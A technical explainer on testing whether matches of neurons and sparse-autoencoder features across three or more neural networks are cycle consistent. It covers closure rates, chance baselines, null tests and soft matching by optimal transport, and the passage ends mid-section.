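# Cycle consistency as a test for matching neurons and features across several neural networks

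## Matching units between networks and following a match around a loop

Matchings between three or more collections of objects are cycle consistent if following the matches from any object in the first collection, through each of the others and back, always leads to the original object. Here, each collection contains the neurons of one trained neural network, or features that researchers extract from those neurons. People match them mainly to find out whether separately trained networks learn the same things, or to merge several networks into one by averaging their weights, which works badly unless corresponding neurons are lined up first.

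### Why neurons need matching

A layer of a simple neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes every result through the same nonlinear function. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. The order of the neurons does not matter. If we swap neurons 17 and 40, together with their incoming weights, and also swap columns 17 and 40 in the next layer's weight matrix, the network still gives the same output for every input.

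Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and write it with a permutation matrix $P$, a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying a list by $P$ reorders it, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ restores the old order. If layer $\ell$ has weights $W_\ell$ and constants $b_\ell$, the reordered network has

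$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^\top .$$

The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after it gives the same result, and the $P^\top$ in the next layer cancels the $P$. Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{3498}$ such rearrangements for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. By comparison, the observable universe has about $10^{82}$ atoms. Which arrangement a training run ends up in depends only on the random seed. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 17 in one network to resemble neuron 17 in another, even if both networks have learned exactly the same set of neurons.

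### Matching two networks by their activations

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, developed a method that later papers still follow in outline. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They then ran the networks on the same validation images and recorded the activations of every unit. (A unit is whatever one is matching: a neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer, or a feature of the kind described below.) Next, they computed the correlation between the activations of each unit in one network and each unit in the same layer of another. The first layer has 96 channels, so comparing it across two networks gives a 96 by 96 table of correlations. Correlation ignores scale, so two units that respond to the same images count as alike even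 if one responds twice as strongly.

There are two common ways to get a match from the table. The simpler one pairs each unit with its most correlated partner, which may give several units the same partner. The other makes the match one-to-one by choosing one cell in every row and every column to maximize the sum of the chosen correlations. This is the assignment problem, which standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve exactly and efficiently.

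Matching each unit to its best partner and matching units one-to-one can give different answers. Suppose unit $a_1$ correlates at 0.9 with $b_1$ and 0.8 with $b_2$, while $a_2$ correlates at 0.8 with $b_1$ and 0.1 with $b_2$. Both units of A have $b_1$ as their best partner. The one-to-one match pairs $a_2$ with $b_1$ and $a_1$ with $b_2$, even though $a_1$ correlates more strongly with $b_1$, because this pairing totals 1.6 and the alternative totals only 1.0.

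Li and colleagues found that both methods picked the same partner for most units. The best available correlation ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, and where the methods differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated with the unit. They guessed that this happens because one network might use six filters to represent faces where another uses five. Five of the six are matched well, and the sixth is matched with whatever remains. One-to-one matching always assigns a partner, even when no good one exists, and a leftover unit's partner in one network need not correspond to its partner in the next.

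The solution of the assignment problem is itself a permutation matrix. From here on, $P_{BA}$ denotes the match that carries A's units to B's: the entry in row $j$, column $i$ is 1 if A's unit $i$ has B's unit $j$ as its partner, and 0 otherwise. Ainsworth and colleagues derive activation matching as a regression. In this notation, with $z^A_t$ and $z^B_t$ for the activations of the two layers on input $t$,

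$$P_{BA} = \arg\min_P \sum_t \lVert z^B_t - P z^A_t \rVert^2 .$$

Reordering a list does not change the sum of its squared entries, so minimising this distance means maximising the sum of products between paired units, which is again an assignment problem. They report that a table of correlations works equally well. Each layer is matched independently.

### Matching by weights

Weight matching compares neurons by their weights, without using any inputs. Two first-layer neurons with the same incoming weights and bias compute the same thing, so one can pair neurons whose weights are close. In deeper layers, a neuron's incoming weights follow the order of the previous layer's neurons, so comparing them requires a match for that layer. Comparing outgoing weights requires a match for the next layer. Weight matching therefore has to choose the permutations of all layers together to bring the two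 networks' weights as close as possible. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best one.

To work around this, they start with the units in every layer in their original order, then go through the layers in random order, solving an ordinary assignment problem for each one while holding its neighbours fixed. They repeat this until nothing changes, which generally takes seconds or a few minutes. In their merging experiments, this performed about as well as activation matching, which is surprising for a method that uses no data.

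The random sequence makes the result depend on the seed, though. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024), in *C²M³*, reran the procedure on the same pair of networks with different optimisation seeds, and the accuracy of the merged network varied by up to 10%. The same algorithm can therefore return several different weight matches for the same two networks, which matters for anyone who later chains such matches together.

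### Matching sparse autoencoder features

Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor objects for comparison. Many researchers now match features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the usual form. For an activation vector $h$,

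$$z = \sigma(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec} z + b_{dec},$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active, most entries being zero, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector (row $i$ of $W_{enc}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector (column $i$ of $W_{dec}$), the direction that it adds to the reconstruction.

SAE features have the same ordering problem as neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder together gives an SAE that looks different but contains exactly the same features. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then filled the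 table with cosine similarities, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, and only 42% of the features met this standard.

That percentage depends heavily on how the SAE is trained. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied the same rule to SAEs from three seeds on a smaller Pythia model. Fewer than 2% of the live features were shared under ordinary training, compared with about 35% when they added a penalty on large weights, though the penalty also left most of the dictionary dead. The choice of matching algorithm seems to matter much less. Gerasimov and colleagues matched each feature to the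 one with the nearest decoder vector, and when they checked this against the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%.

Decoder vectors are comparable only if both SAEs read from the same place in the same model, because, as Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, the vectors are otherwise not in the same space. Features from two different language models have to be matched by their activations instead. *Towards Universality* (2024) does this for Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures. It runs both models on the same million tokens of text and finds, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature with the highest correlation. Matches across models tend to be weaker than matches across seeds. In *SharedSAE* (2026), the median correlation between a feature and its best partner in a different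 model was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on one model from different seeds.

Matching features by decoder direction can give different results from matching them by activation. Suvorikova and colleagues construct deliberately extreme cases in which two features have identical decoder vectors but never fire together, and others in which two features' activations are always proportional but their decoder vectors are perpendicular. A milder gap also appears in ordinary training. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with a known dictionary, and one standard SAE recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.98, while its activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. The result of following matches around a loop therefore applies only to the similarity measure used to make them.

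### The loop test

Take three networks A, B and C and match each pair. The product $P_{CB}P_{BA}$, read from right to left, carries A's units to B and then on to C. This is a composed match from A to C, as opposed to the direct match $P_{CA}$, which someone computed from A and C alone. Following the composed match with $P_{AC}$ brings the units home, and the test is whether

$$P_{AC}\,P_{CB}\,P_{BA} = I ,$$

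where $I$ is the identity matrix, the permutation that leaves everything in place. Crisostomi and colleagues use this form for neurons. If $P_{AC}$ is the inverse of $P_{CA}$, the equation holds exactly when the composed match and the direct match from A to C agree on every unit.

A small example, with three units in each network:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{P_{AC}}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{P_{CB}}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{P_{BA}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

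Unit $a_1$ maps to $b_2$, then to $c_3$, and then to $a_2$. Unit $a_2$ maps to $b_3$, then to $c_2$, and then to $a_1$. Only $a_3$ returns to itself, through $b_1$ and $c_1$. The closure rate, the share of units that return to themselves, is one third.

This check does not work with only two networks. If the match from B to A is the reverse of the match from A to B, then $P_{AB}P_{BA} = P_{BA}^\top P_{BA} = I$ because the inverse of a permutation matrix is its transpose. This holds for any match, so even a random pairing passes. *An Optimization Approach to Improving Collections of Shape Maps* (Nguyen, Ben-Chen and colleagues, 2011) notes that loops of two are also consistent by definition when matching three-dimensional shapes, and therefore begins with loops of three.

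The two-step return can fail if one computes the two directions separately. Crisostomi and colleagues point out that the permutation optimised to align A to B need not be the inverse of the one optimised to align B to A. With best-partner matching, the return fails routinely because $a_2$'s best partner may have $a_1$ as its own best partner. These failures give some information about the optimiser or about competition for partners, but both directions still use only the same two networks.

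A third network adds evidence that neither of the others contains. The direct match from A to C comes from a table in which B plays no part, and nothing in the three assignment problems forces their solutions to agree. Nor does a decent similarity at each step guarantee a decent similarity overall. If $a$ correlates with $b$ at $r$, and $b$ with $c$ at $s$, all on the same inputs, then the correlation between $a$ and $c$ can be as low as

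$$rs - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)} .$$

If both correlations are 0.9, the lower bound is 0.62, and the link from $a$ to $c$ is safe enough. If both are 0.7, the bound is −0.02, so $a$ and $c$ may be unrelated. The same bound holds for cosine similarities, so two SAE matches that each barely exceed the usual 0.7 threshold can link two unrelated features.

If matches are one-to-one and the match from B to A is always the inverse of the match from A to B, checking every triple of networks is enough to establish consistency over longer loops. *Unsupervised Deep Graph Matching Based on Cycle Consistency* (2023) cites this equivalence as a well-known result. Take a loop from A through B, C and D back to A. If the triple A, B, C closes, the direct step from A to C can replace the steps from A to B to C, which leaves the triple A, C, D. The argument requires a direct match between every pair of networks,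 and the triples must close exactly. Soft matches, which divide each unit's weight among several partners, generally have no such inverse and need a different score.

### Where the idea came from, and three readings of a failure

The loop test comes from computer vision. In *Disambiguating Visual Relations Using Loop Constraints*, Zach, Klopschitz and Pollefeys (2010) wanted to reconstruct scenes from many photographs, but repeated structures such as rows of identical windows produced false matches that they could not detect by examining a single pair of images. They chained the estimated transformations between images around cycles and used the cycles that failed to close to infer which relations were probably false. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues applied the idea to three-dimensional shapes, where symmetry is the typical cause of false matches, since a map that sends a figure's right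 hand to another figure's left hand preserves distances as well as the correct map does. In *Solving the multi-way matching problem by permutation synchronization*, Pachauri, Kondor and Singh (2013) required matches to be consistent around loops and computed all the matches between many images jointly, because one early error in a chain of pairwise matches spoils many later ones.

People now interpret a loop that fails to close between neural networks in three ways, two of which already appear in this history. Zach and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues take the failure to mean that at least one match in the loop is wrong, and they try to find it. Pachauri and colleagues, and later Crisostomi and colleagues, attribute the failure to matching pair by pair, which can be avoided by matching every network to a common reference space so that loops close by construction. The third interpretation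 is specific to learned representations and goes back to Li and colleagues, who found that networks share small groups of dimensions without sharing the individual units that span them. If that is right, single units are the wrong things to match, and a loop can fail to close even where the networks agree.

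## Scoring loop error for one-to-one matches

All three interpretations are based on how far a loop is from closing. For one-to-one matches, the natural measure is the closure rate.

### The closure rate

Let $L = P_{AC}P_{CB}P_{BA}$ be the product around the loop, for networks with $n$ units each. $L$ is itself a permutation matrix, so its $i$-th diagonal entry is 1 if unit $i$ returns to itself and 0 if it does not. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, counts the units that return. Hence

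$$\text{closure rate} = \frac{\operatorname{tr} L}{n}, \qquad \text{loop error} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{tr} L}{n}.$$

*Fast, Accurate and Memory-Efficient Partial Permutation Synchronization* (Li, Shi and Lerman, 2022) uses the same loop error for points in photographs. The paper writes it as one minus the share of points on which the direct and composed matches agree.

Another way to express the error is the squared Frobenius distance between $L$ and the identity, meaning the sum of the squared entries of $L - I$. Both matrices contain exactly $n$ ones, so

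$$\lVert L - I \rVert_F^2 = \lVert L \rVert_F^2 + \lVert I \rVert_F^2 - 2\operatorname{tr} L = 2(n - \operatorname{tr} L).$$

Each unit that fails to return adds 2 to the squared distance, because its column has a 0 instead of a 1 on the diagonal and a 1 instead of a 0 somewhere else. The squared distance is therefore $2n$ times the loop error.

In this example, networks A, B and C have five units each. The match from A to B sends 1→2, 2→1, 3→3, 4→5 and 5→4. The match from B to C sends 1→1, 2→3, 3→2, 4→4 and 5→5, and the match from C to A sends 1→2, 2→3, 3→1, 4→5 and 5→4. None of these matches is the identity, but all five units return to themselves after the full loop. If the match from C to A instead sends 4→4 and 5→5, units 4 and 5 swap places and only the other three return to themselves.

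| Start | In B | In C | Returns as | Returns as, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_2$ | $c_3$ | $a_1$ | $a_1$ |
| $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $c_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_2$ |
| $a_3$ | $b_3$ | $c_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_3$ |
| $a_4$ | $b_5$ | $c_5$ | $a_4$ | $a_5$ |
| $a_5$ | $b_4$ | $c_4$ | $a_5$ | $a_4$ |

Units 4 and 5 have swapped places, so the closure rate is 3/5 and the squared distance is $2(5-3) = 4$. A closure rate of 4/5 is impossible because a unit that doesn't return to its own position must end at another unit's position, so any failure involves at least two units.

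We know that the match from C to A is the one that changed, but the loop error alone can't show this, because swapping the partners of units 4 and 5 in any one of the three matches would close the loop again. Lerman and Shi (2019), in *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, assume that a correct match exists for every pair of networks. They prove that if all but one of the matches in a loop are correct, the loop error equals the share of units to which the remaining match gives a wrong partner. If other matches are also wrong, the two numbers can differ by at most the sum of those matches' errors. A loop error of 2/5 may therefore come from one bad match or from smaller errors in several. Telling these cases apart requires a fourth network, so that each pair belongs to more than one triangle.

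### Starting from a different network

Starting the same loop at B gives the product $P_{BA}P_{AC}P_{CB}$, which equals $P_{BA}\,L\,P_{BA}^{-1}$. Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace, so the closure rate is the same from every starting point. In the example, $b_4$ returns as $b_5$ and $c_4$ as $c_5$. Reversing the loop gives the transpose of $L$, which has the same diagonal.

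Renumbering the units of a network makes no difference either. Salahshour (2026), in *What a collective can hold in common*, proves this for animals that each represent the world in a private code and translate between codes. Renumbering preserves both the number of units that return to themselves and the cycles the others form, but the closure rate measures only the first. Among six units, a loop that swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 has a closure rate of 2/6, and so does a loop that sends 1→2→3→4→1. A property survives the first loop if both members of each pair share it, but survives the second only if all four units do. Listing the cycles along with the rate is useful because a layer in which only near-duplicates trade places has less serious errors than one in which hundreds of units form a single long cycle.

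### Closure by chance

Suppose one of the three matches is a permutation chosen uniformly at random. Then $L$ is also uniformly random, whatever the other two matches are. Each of the $n$ units returns with probability $1/n$, so on average one unit returns, regardless of the size of the layer. The chance level of the closure rate is therefore $1/n$, which is 20% for five units and 0.2% for 512.

In large layers, the number of units that return by chance almost exactly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Ten or more would return in about one in nine million random permutations, so a closure rate of even 2% in a layer of 512 units is far above chance. With only five units, a high closure rate is much more likely to occur by chance. Of the 120 possible permutations, 11 leave at least three units in place, so a rate of at least 3/5, as in the example, would occur by chance 9% of the time.

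If the matches are random, full closure has probability $1/n!$, because once two of them are fixed, exactly one of the $n!$ candidates for the third closes the triangle. Salahshour's example has three individuals with six categories each, so the probability is 1 in 720. Salahshour warns that this is only a reference point, because learning can correlate the matches and make full closure far more likely.

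Reporting only the best of several runs also raises the chance level. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, a 2025 comparison of deep neural networks with human similarity judgments, reports the best matching rate found in 500 runs of an optimiser. It therefore simulates chance by drawing 500 random matches, keeping the best one, and repeating this 1,000 times. Anyone who reruns weight matching with several seeds and reports the loop that closed best needs the same kind of baseline. The best of 500 random permutations of a large layer typically leaves about five units in place, compared with about one for a single random permutation.

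### How many loops there are to check

Five networks, A to E, with a match for every pair form 10 triangles, but only six of the triangles are independent. The four matches that connect A to the other networks contain no loop, so we can renumber the units of B, C, D and E to make each of these matches the identity. Each of the other six matches completes exactly one triangle through A. If all six triangles close, these six matches are also the identity, so every other loop must close too. For example, going around the triangle BCD is equivalent to going around ABC, ACD and ADB in turn, because the steps to and from A cancel out.

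In general, a set of matches that connects all $N$ networks without forming a loop (a spanning tree) uses $N - 1$ of the $E$ matched pairs, which leaves

$$E - (N - 1) = E - N + 1$$

independent loops. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* provides a numerical check of the argument. That 2026 paper fits maps within the representations of three language models, removes the error along a spanning tree, and compares what is left on each remaining edge with the error of the corresponding loop. The two agree to within a few millionths, while the loop errors themselves average between 4.4 and 5.5.

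Checking every loop is out of the question for large collections. As Guibas, Huang and Liang (2019), in *A Condition Number for Joint Optimization of Cycle-Consistent Networks*, point out, the number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of objects. Five fully matched networks have 37 loops if we count those of length four and five, ten have 556,014, and twenty have more than $10^{17}$. The independent loops number only 6, 36 and 171. (Joint methods such as the spectral method of Pachauri and colleagues avoid listing loops altogether.)

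A set of loops whose closure guarantees that all the others close is a kind of cycle basis. An ordinary basis in graph theory generates every other loop by adding loops together and cancelling the edges they share, but Guibas and colleagues show that all the loops in some such bases can close while another loop stays open. Their kind of basis also requires every intermediate step of the construction to be a single loop without repeated vertices. They conjecture that recognising whether an arbitrary set of loops qualifies is NP-hard, so they start from a spanning tree, which always works. If every pair of networks is matched, a tree centred on one network gives only triangles. If some pairs are not, longer loops can be unavoidable. For example, five networks matched in a ring have one loop, of length five, and no triangles. Methods for detecting bad matches mostly use triangles because, according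 to *Efficient Detection of Long Consistent Cycles and its Application to Distributed Synchronization* (2024), the computation needed for one leading method grows exponentially with the length of the loops.

The guarantee holds only when loops close exactly. If ABC, ACD and ADB each have a loop error of 5%, the error of BCD can be anything up to 15%. Loops rarely close exactly in trained networks, so it is better to compute the error for all ten triangles, which takes almost no computation once the matches exist. The ten errors are not independent, so an error bar computed as if they were will be too narrow.

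### Counting units or weighing the damage

The closure rate treats every unit that goes astray as equally lost. Suppose that in the five-unit example $a_4$ and $a_5$ respond almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Then it hardly matters that they trade places. One can take this into account by averaging the correlation between each unit and the unit it returns as:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}\!\left(a_i, a_{L(i)}\right),$$

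where $L(i)$ is the number under which unit $i$ comes back. With a correlation of 0.98 the score is 0.992, and with a correlation of 0 it is 0.6, while the closure rate is 0.6 in both cases. The chance level is different here, though. A random loop scores the average correlation between units of the layer, which can be well above $1/n$ if many of them respond to similar things.

Loop error can also be measured as a distance in weight space. If $w_i$ is the list of incoming weights of unit $i$, a loop moves the layer by a squared distance of $\sum_i \lVert w_i - w_{L(i)} \rVert^2$. When all the $w_i$ have the same length $r$ and are perpendicular to each other, each unit that doesn't return to itself adds $2r^2$, and the result is $r^2$ times the Frobenius distance above. Otherwise, units with large or unusual weights count for more. The distance depends on the size of the network and the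 scale of its weights, so the values of about 41 that Crisostomi and colleagues report for loops of pairwise matches are hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is a random permutation of the layer, whose expected squared distance is $2\sum_i \lVert w_i - \bar w \rVert^2$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the $w_i$. In deeper layers, the distance also includes the effect of reordering the previous layer's units, so it mixes the errors of neighbouring layers, whereas the closure rate is calculated separately for each layer.

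A large distance does not mean that the network has become any worse. The loop only reorders A's units, so the network that comes back still computes the same function. The harm appears only when someone averages the two. Crisostomi and colleagues measure it with the loss barrier, which for two networks with weights $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ is

$$\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\Theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big).$$

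If $\Theta_B$ is A after being mapped around the loop, the two have the same loss, and the barrier is the highest loss on the line between them minus the loss of A.

A round trip can also be scored by how well the model performs afterwards. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) fits rotation-like maps between models that embed images and text in a common space, then checks whether classification accuracy is preserved after a round trip. This score doesn't involve individual units. Which score to use depends on what the matches are for. Carrying a unit's label from A over to C requires the count, because a label on the wrong unit is wrong even if the two units are similar. The barrier matters more for merging networks.

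### Matches that depend on direction

The algebra so far assumes that the match from B to A is the inverse of the match from A to B. If one computes the two directions separately, each pair has its own two-step loop, with closure rate $\operatorname{tr}(P_{AB}P_{BA})/n$, and each triangle has two closure rates, one for each direction of travel. Five networks then have 20 matches and $20 - 5 + 1 = 16$ independent loops, the six from before and ten two-step ones. It makes sense to report the two-step rates separately because they show how much of the failure occurs without a third network. Using the transpose of $P_{AB}$ as the match from B to A would hide this failure.

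Best-partner matches generally have no inverse. Gerasimov and colleagues prefer this method for SAE features because it takes much less computation than the Hungarian algorithm and gives each feature its own stability score. The closure rate still works. Every column of $L$ contains exactly one 1, so the trace counts the units that return, the formula for the Frobenius distance holds, and the result does not depend on the starting network. But the count of independent loops relies on inverses, so it no longer applies. Guibas and colleagues note that finding the smallest sufficient set of checks is an open problem for maps that run in only one direction.

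A common remedy is to keep a pair only if each unit is the other's best partner. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this to find neurons that recur across models. Every remaining pair closes its two-step loop by construction, but many units end up with no partner.

### Units without a partner

A unit with no partner in the next network cannot return, and counting it as a failure may be unfair. Suppose that, in the original version of the five-unit example, A never learned anything like $b_4$ and $c_4$, so a similarity threshold removes the pairs $a_5$–$b_4$ and $c_4$–$a_5$. The closure rate falls to 4/5, even though no two matches contradict each other.

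Li, Shi and Lerman deal with this by calling a triangle consistent if, whenever two matches chain together to give a unit a partner, the direct match gives it the same partner. They score the failures by

$$1 - \frac{3t}{m_A + m_B + m_C},$$

where $t$ is the number of units that complete the loop and return to themselves, and $m_B$ is the number of units that the two matches through B carry all the way from A to C, with $m_A$ and $m_C$ defined likewise. In the case just described, all four numbers are 4 and the error is 0. If the threshold removes only the pair $a_5$–$b_4$, then $b_4$ still leads through $c_4$ to $a_5$ with no direct match to confirm it. Now $t = 4$, the other three numbers add up to 13, and the error is 1/13. When every unit has a partner, the formula reduces to the ordinary loop error.

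This score can look excellent merely because a strict threshold has removed the doubtful pairs, and the remaining pairs easily lead back to the starting unit. Researchers should therefore also report the share of units that have a partner at every step of the loop. If each of three matches covered 42% of the features, as in the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, and coverage were independent across matches, only 7% of the features would have a partner at every step.

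With many networks and many gaps, one can replace loops with a graph in which every unit of every network is a point and every matched pair is a line. *Scalable Cluster-Consistency Statistics for Robust Multi-Object Matching* (2022) uses such a graph for points in photographs. The matches are consistent if every connected group of points is complete, with a line between any two of its members. In the closed five-unit example, the graph consists of five separate triangles. After the change, three triangles remain and the other six units form one incomplete group, the ring $a_4$–$b_5$–$c_5$–$a_5$–$b_4$–$c_4$. The graph therefore shows which units are affected but not which match is wrong.

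### Null tests

Beating $1/n$ shows only that the matches are not random permutations. A matcher can beat it even on networks that share nothing of interest, by pairing units that are similarly active or that drift similarly over a text. To measure how much closure this produces, one has to break the correspondence between the networks' inputs, rerun the whole matching procedure, and compare the results.

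The simplest way to estimate a chance baseline is to keep one network's activations in order and shuffle the other's, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends for similarity scores in general. In the study of recurring neurons, shuffling one model's input positions preserved each neuron's distribution of activations, but the number of mutual best partners fell to only about 20 to 100.

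Shuffling assumes that, if the networks were unrelated, any pairing of their samples would be equally likely. This fails for consecutive words or video frames, where each activation resembles the one before. Two slowly varying signals tend to correlate by chance much more than two shuffled ones. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares several null tests on brain signals that follow a stimulus, and finds that shuffling gives by far the narrowest range of chance correlations, which makes chance correlations look significant. Sliding one signal along the other or scrambling the phases of its frequencies preserves its smoothness. Another option is to pair the recording with a stretch of stimulus from a different time. These tests give differently shaped distributions, and there is no true distribution to compare them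 with.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, apply the sliding test to one-to-one matches of SAE features. They recorded activations from three models that process video, sound and text over 13,383 time points of the sitcom *Friends*, and selected about 190 features per model that track human brain responses. They then shifted all of one model's activations by the same number of time steps, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and solved the assignment problem again for each of 12,044 shifts. The real matches had mean correlations between 0.51 and 0.53, at least 13 times the highest value at any shift. The assignment must be solved again for each shift because the Hungarian algorithm picks the best of many accidental correlations, which raises the mean even when the features are unrelated. A test that kept the original partners would miss this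 effect.

Their test covers one pair of models at a time. To extend it to a loop, one would shift B by $s$ steps and C by $t$ steps, then compute all three matches and the closure rate. The values $s$, $t$ and $t - s$ would all have to be far from zero so that no two networks are aligned in time. A recording of that length has over a hundred million such combinations, so one would have to sample them. Shifting only B preserves the real match between A and C, and tests the narrower hypothesis that B is unrelated to the other two.

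Weight matching uses no inputs that could be shifted, but one can instead run it on untrained networks of the same architecture. This can give a falsely high closure rate, because the algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues starts with all units in their original order. If it keeps that order for all three pairs, the loop closes perfectly, since $I \cdot I \cdot I = I$. Dead SAE features can cause the same problem when a solver breaks ties by position. Randomly renumbering each network's units before matching removes this artefact. Renumbering cannot change the closure rate of a genuine match, so any drop shows how much of the closure came from the order of the units.

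## Scoring loop error for soft matches

A one-to-one match needs two networks with equally many units, and it cannot represent one feature in A that corresponds to two features in B. Soft matches can, because they divide each unit's weight among several partners. But after a loop, part of a unit's weight may return to it while the rest ends up on other units, even if every match is right.

### Matching as transport

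Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe soft matching as a shipping problem. Each of A's $n_A$ units is a warehouse that holds $1/n_A$ of the total stock, and each of B's $n_B$ units is a warehouse that needs $1/n_B$ of it. Shipping from $i$ to $j$ costs more the more differently the two units respond to the same inputs. A transport plan is a table $P$ of non-negative entries, where $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$. If $c_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one whole stock along that route, the best plan solves

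$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac1{n_A},\qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac1{n_B}.$$

This is the optimal transport problem, which standard methods solve exactly. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses one of them, the network simplex algorithm. If the cost is the squared distance between the two units' responses, the square root of the minimum total cost is the soft matching distance.

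When both networks have the same number of units, splitting a unit's weight among several partners never lowers the minimum cost, so at least one of the best plans is one-to-one. Unless there are ties, soft matching then gives a permutation matrix with $1/n$ in place of each 1. Ties can occur when two networks combine the same features in different ways. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives an example, which we can extend so that the features form a ring. Suppose A's three units respond to the feature pairs (1,2), (3,4) and (5,6), and B's to (2,3), (4,5) and (6,1). If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, each unit in A correlates at 0.5 with two units in B and at 0 with the third. There are two equally good one-to-one matches, and every mixture of them is just as good. Whether a loop through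 A and B closes then depends on which of these plans the solver returns.

The fixed column sums stop a large network from looking similar to everything. In an example by Khosla and Williams, networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units and contains a perfect partner for every unit of both. Best-partner matching gives X and Y a similarity of 1 to Z, although their similarity to each other is 0. Soft matching gives each of them a similarity of only 0.5 to Z, because half of each network's weight has to go to unrelated units in Z. The drawback is that the weight of a unit with no counterpart still has to go to other units, just as in one-to-one matching.

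### Weighting features by energy

Longon and colleagues also apply soft matching to SAE features from networks with different seeds, giving every feature the same weight. Equal weights can force wrong matches when a feature splits. Suppose A has two unrelated features, and B has the same two except that the first is split into two narrower ones. Each of A's features then has weight 1/2, and each of B's has weight 1/3. The two narrow features have a total weight of 2/3, but their parent can supply only 1/2, so the remaining 1/6 has to come from A's other feature. A third of that other feature's weight is therefore matched to unrelated features, even though B contains a perfect copy of the feature.

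Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by weighting each feature by its energy, which is the average of its squared activation. With $h_i$ for the activation of A's feature $i$, the weights and costs are

$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb E[h_i^2]}{\sum_k \mathbb E[h_k^2]}, \qquad c_{ij} = 2\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb E[h_i h_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_i^2]\,\mathbb E[h_j^2]}}\right),$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of B's feature $j$, and B's weights $b_j$ are computed in the same way. The rows of the plan now sum to $a_i$ and the columns to $b_j$. If the narrow features fire on separate parts of their parent's inputs, their energies add up to the parent's, so the parent can supply exactly what they need and nothing leaks.

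*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport to compare individual features. It treats each feature as a distribution over the hidden states on which it fires, computes a transport distance for each pair of features, and then matches every feature to its nearest neighbour. Several features can share the same partner, so the method gives a best match for each feature rather than a transport plan for the whole dictionary.

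### Following fractions around a loop

The entries of a plan are amounts, which we cannot simply multiply. Dividing each row by its sum turns them into fractions:

$$(T_{A\to B})_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}}{a_i}, \qquad (T_{B\to A})_{ji} = \frac{P_{ij}}{b_j}.$$

Each row of $T_{A\to B}$ sums to 1 and gives the shares of unit $i$'s weight that go to each unit of B. Here the rows stand for the starting units, so products read from left to right, and the loop is

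$$L = T_{A\to B}\,T_{B\to C}\,T_{C\to A}.$$

$L_{ii}$ is the share of unit $i$'s weight that returns to it. If all the matches are one-to-one, $L$ is the transpose of the loop matrix used earlier, and each $L_{ii}$ is 0 or 1.

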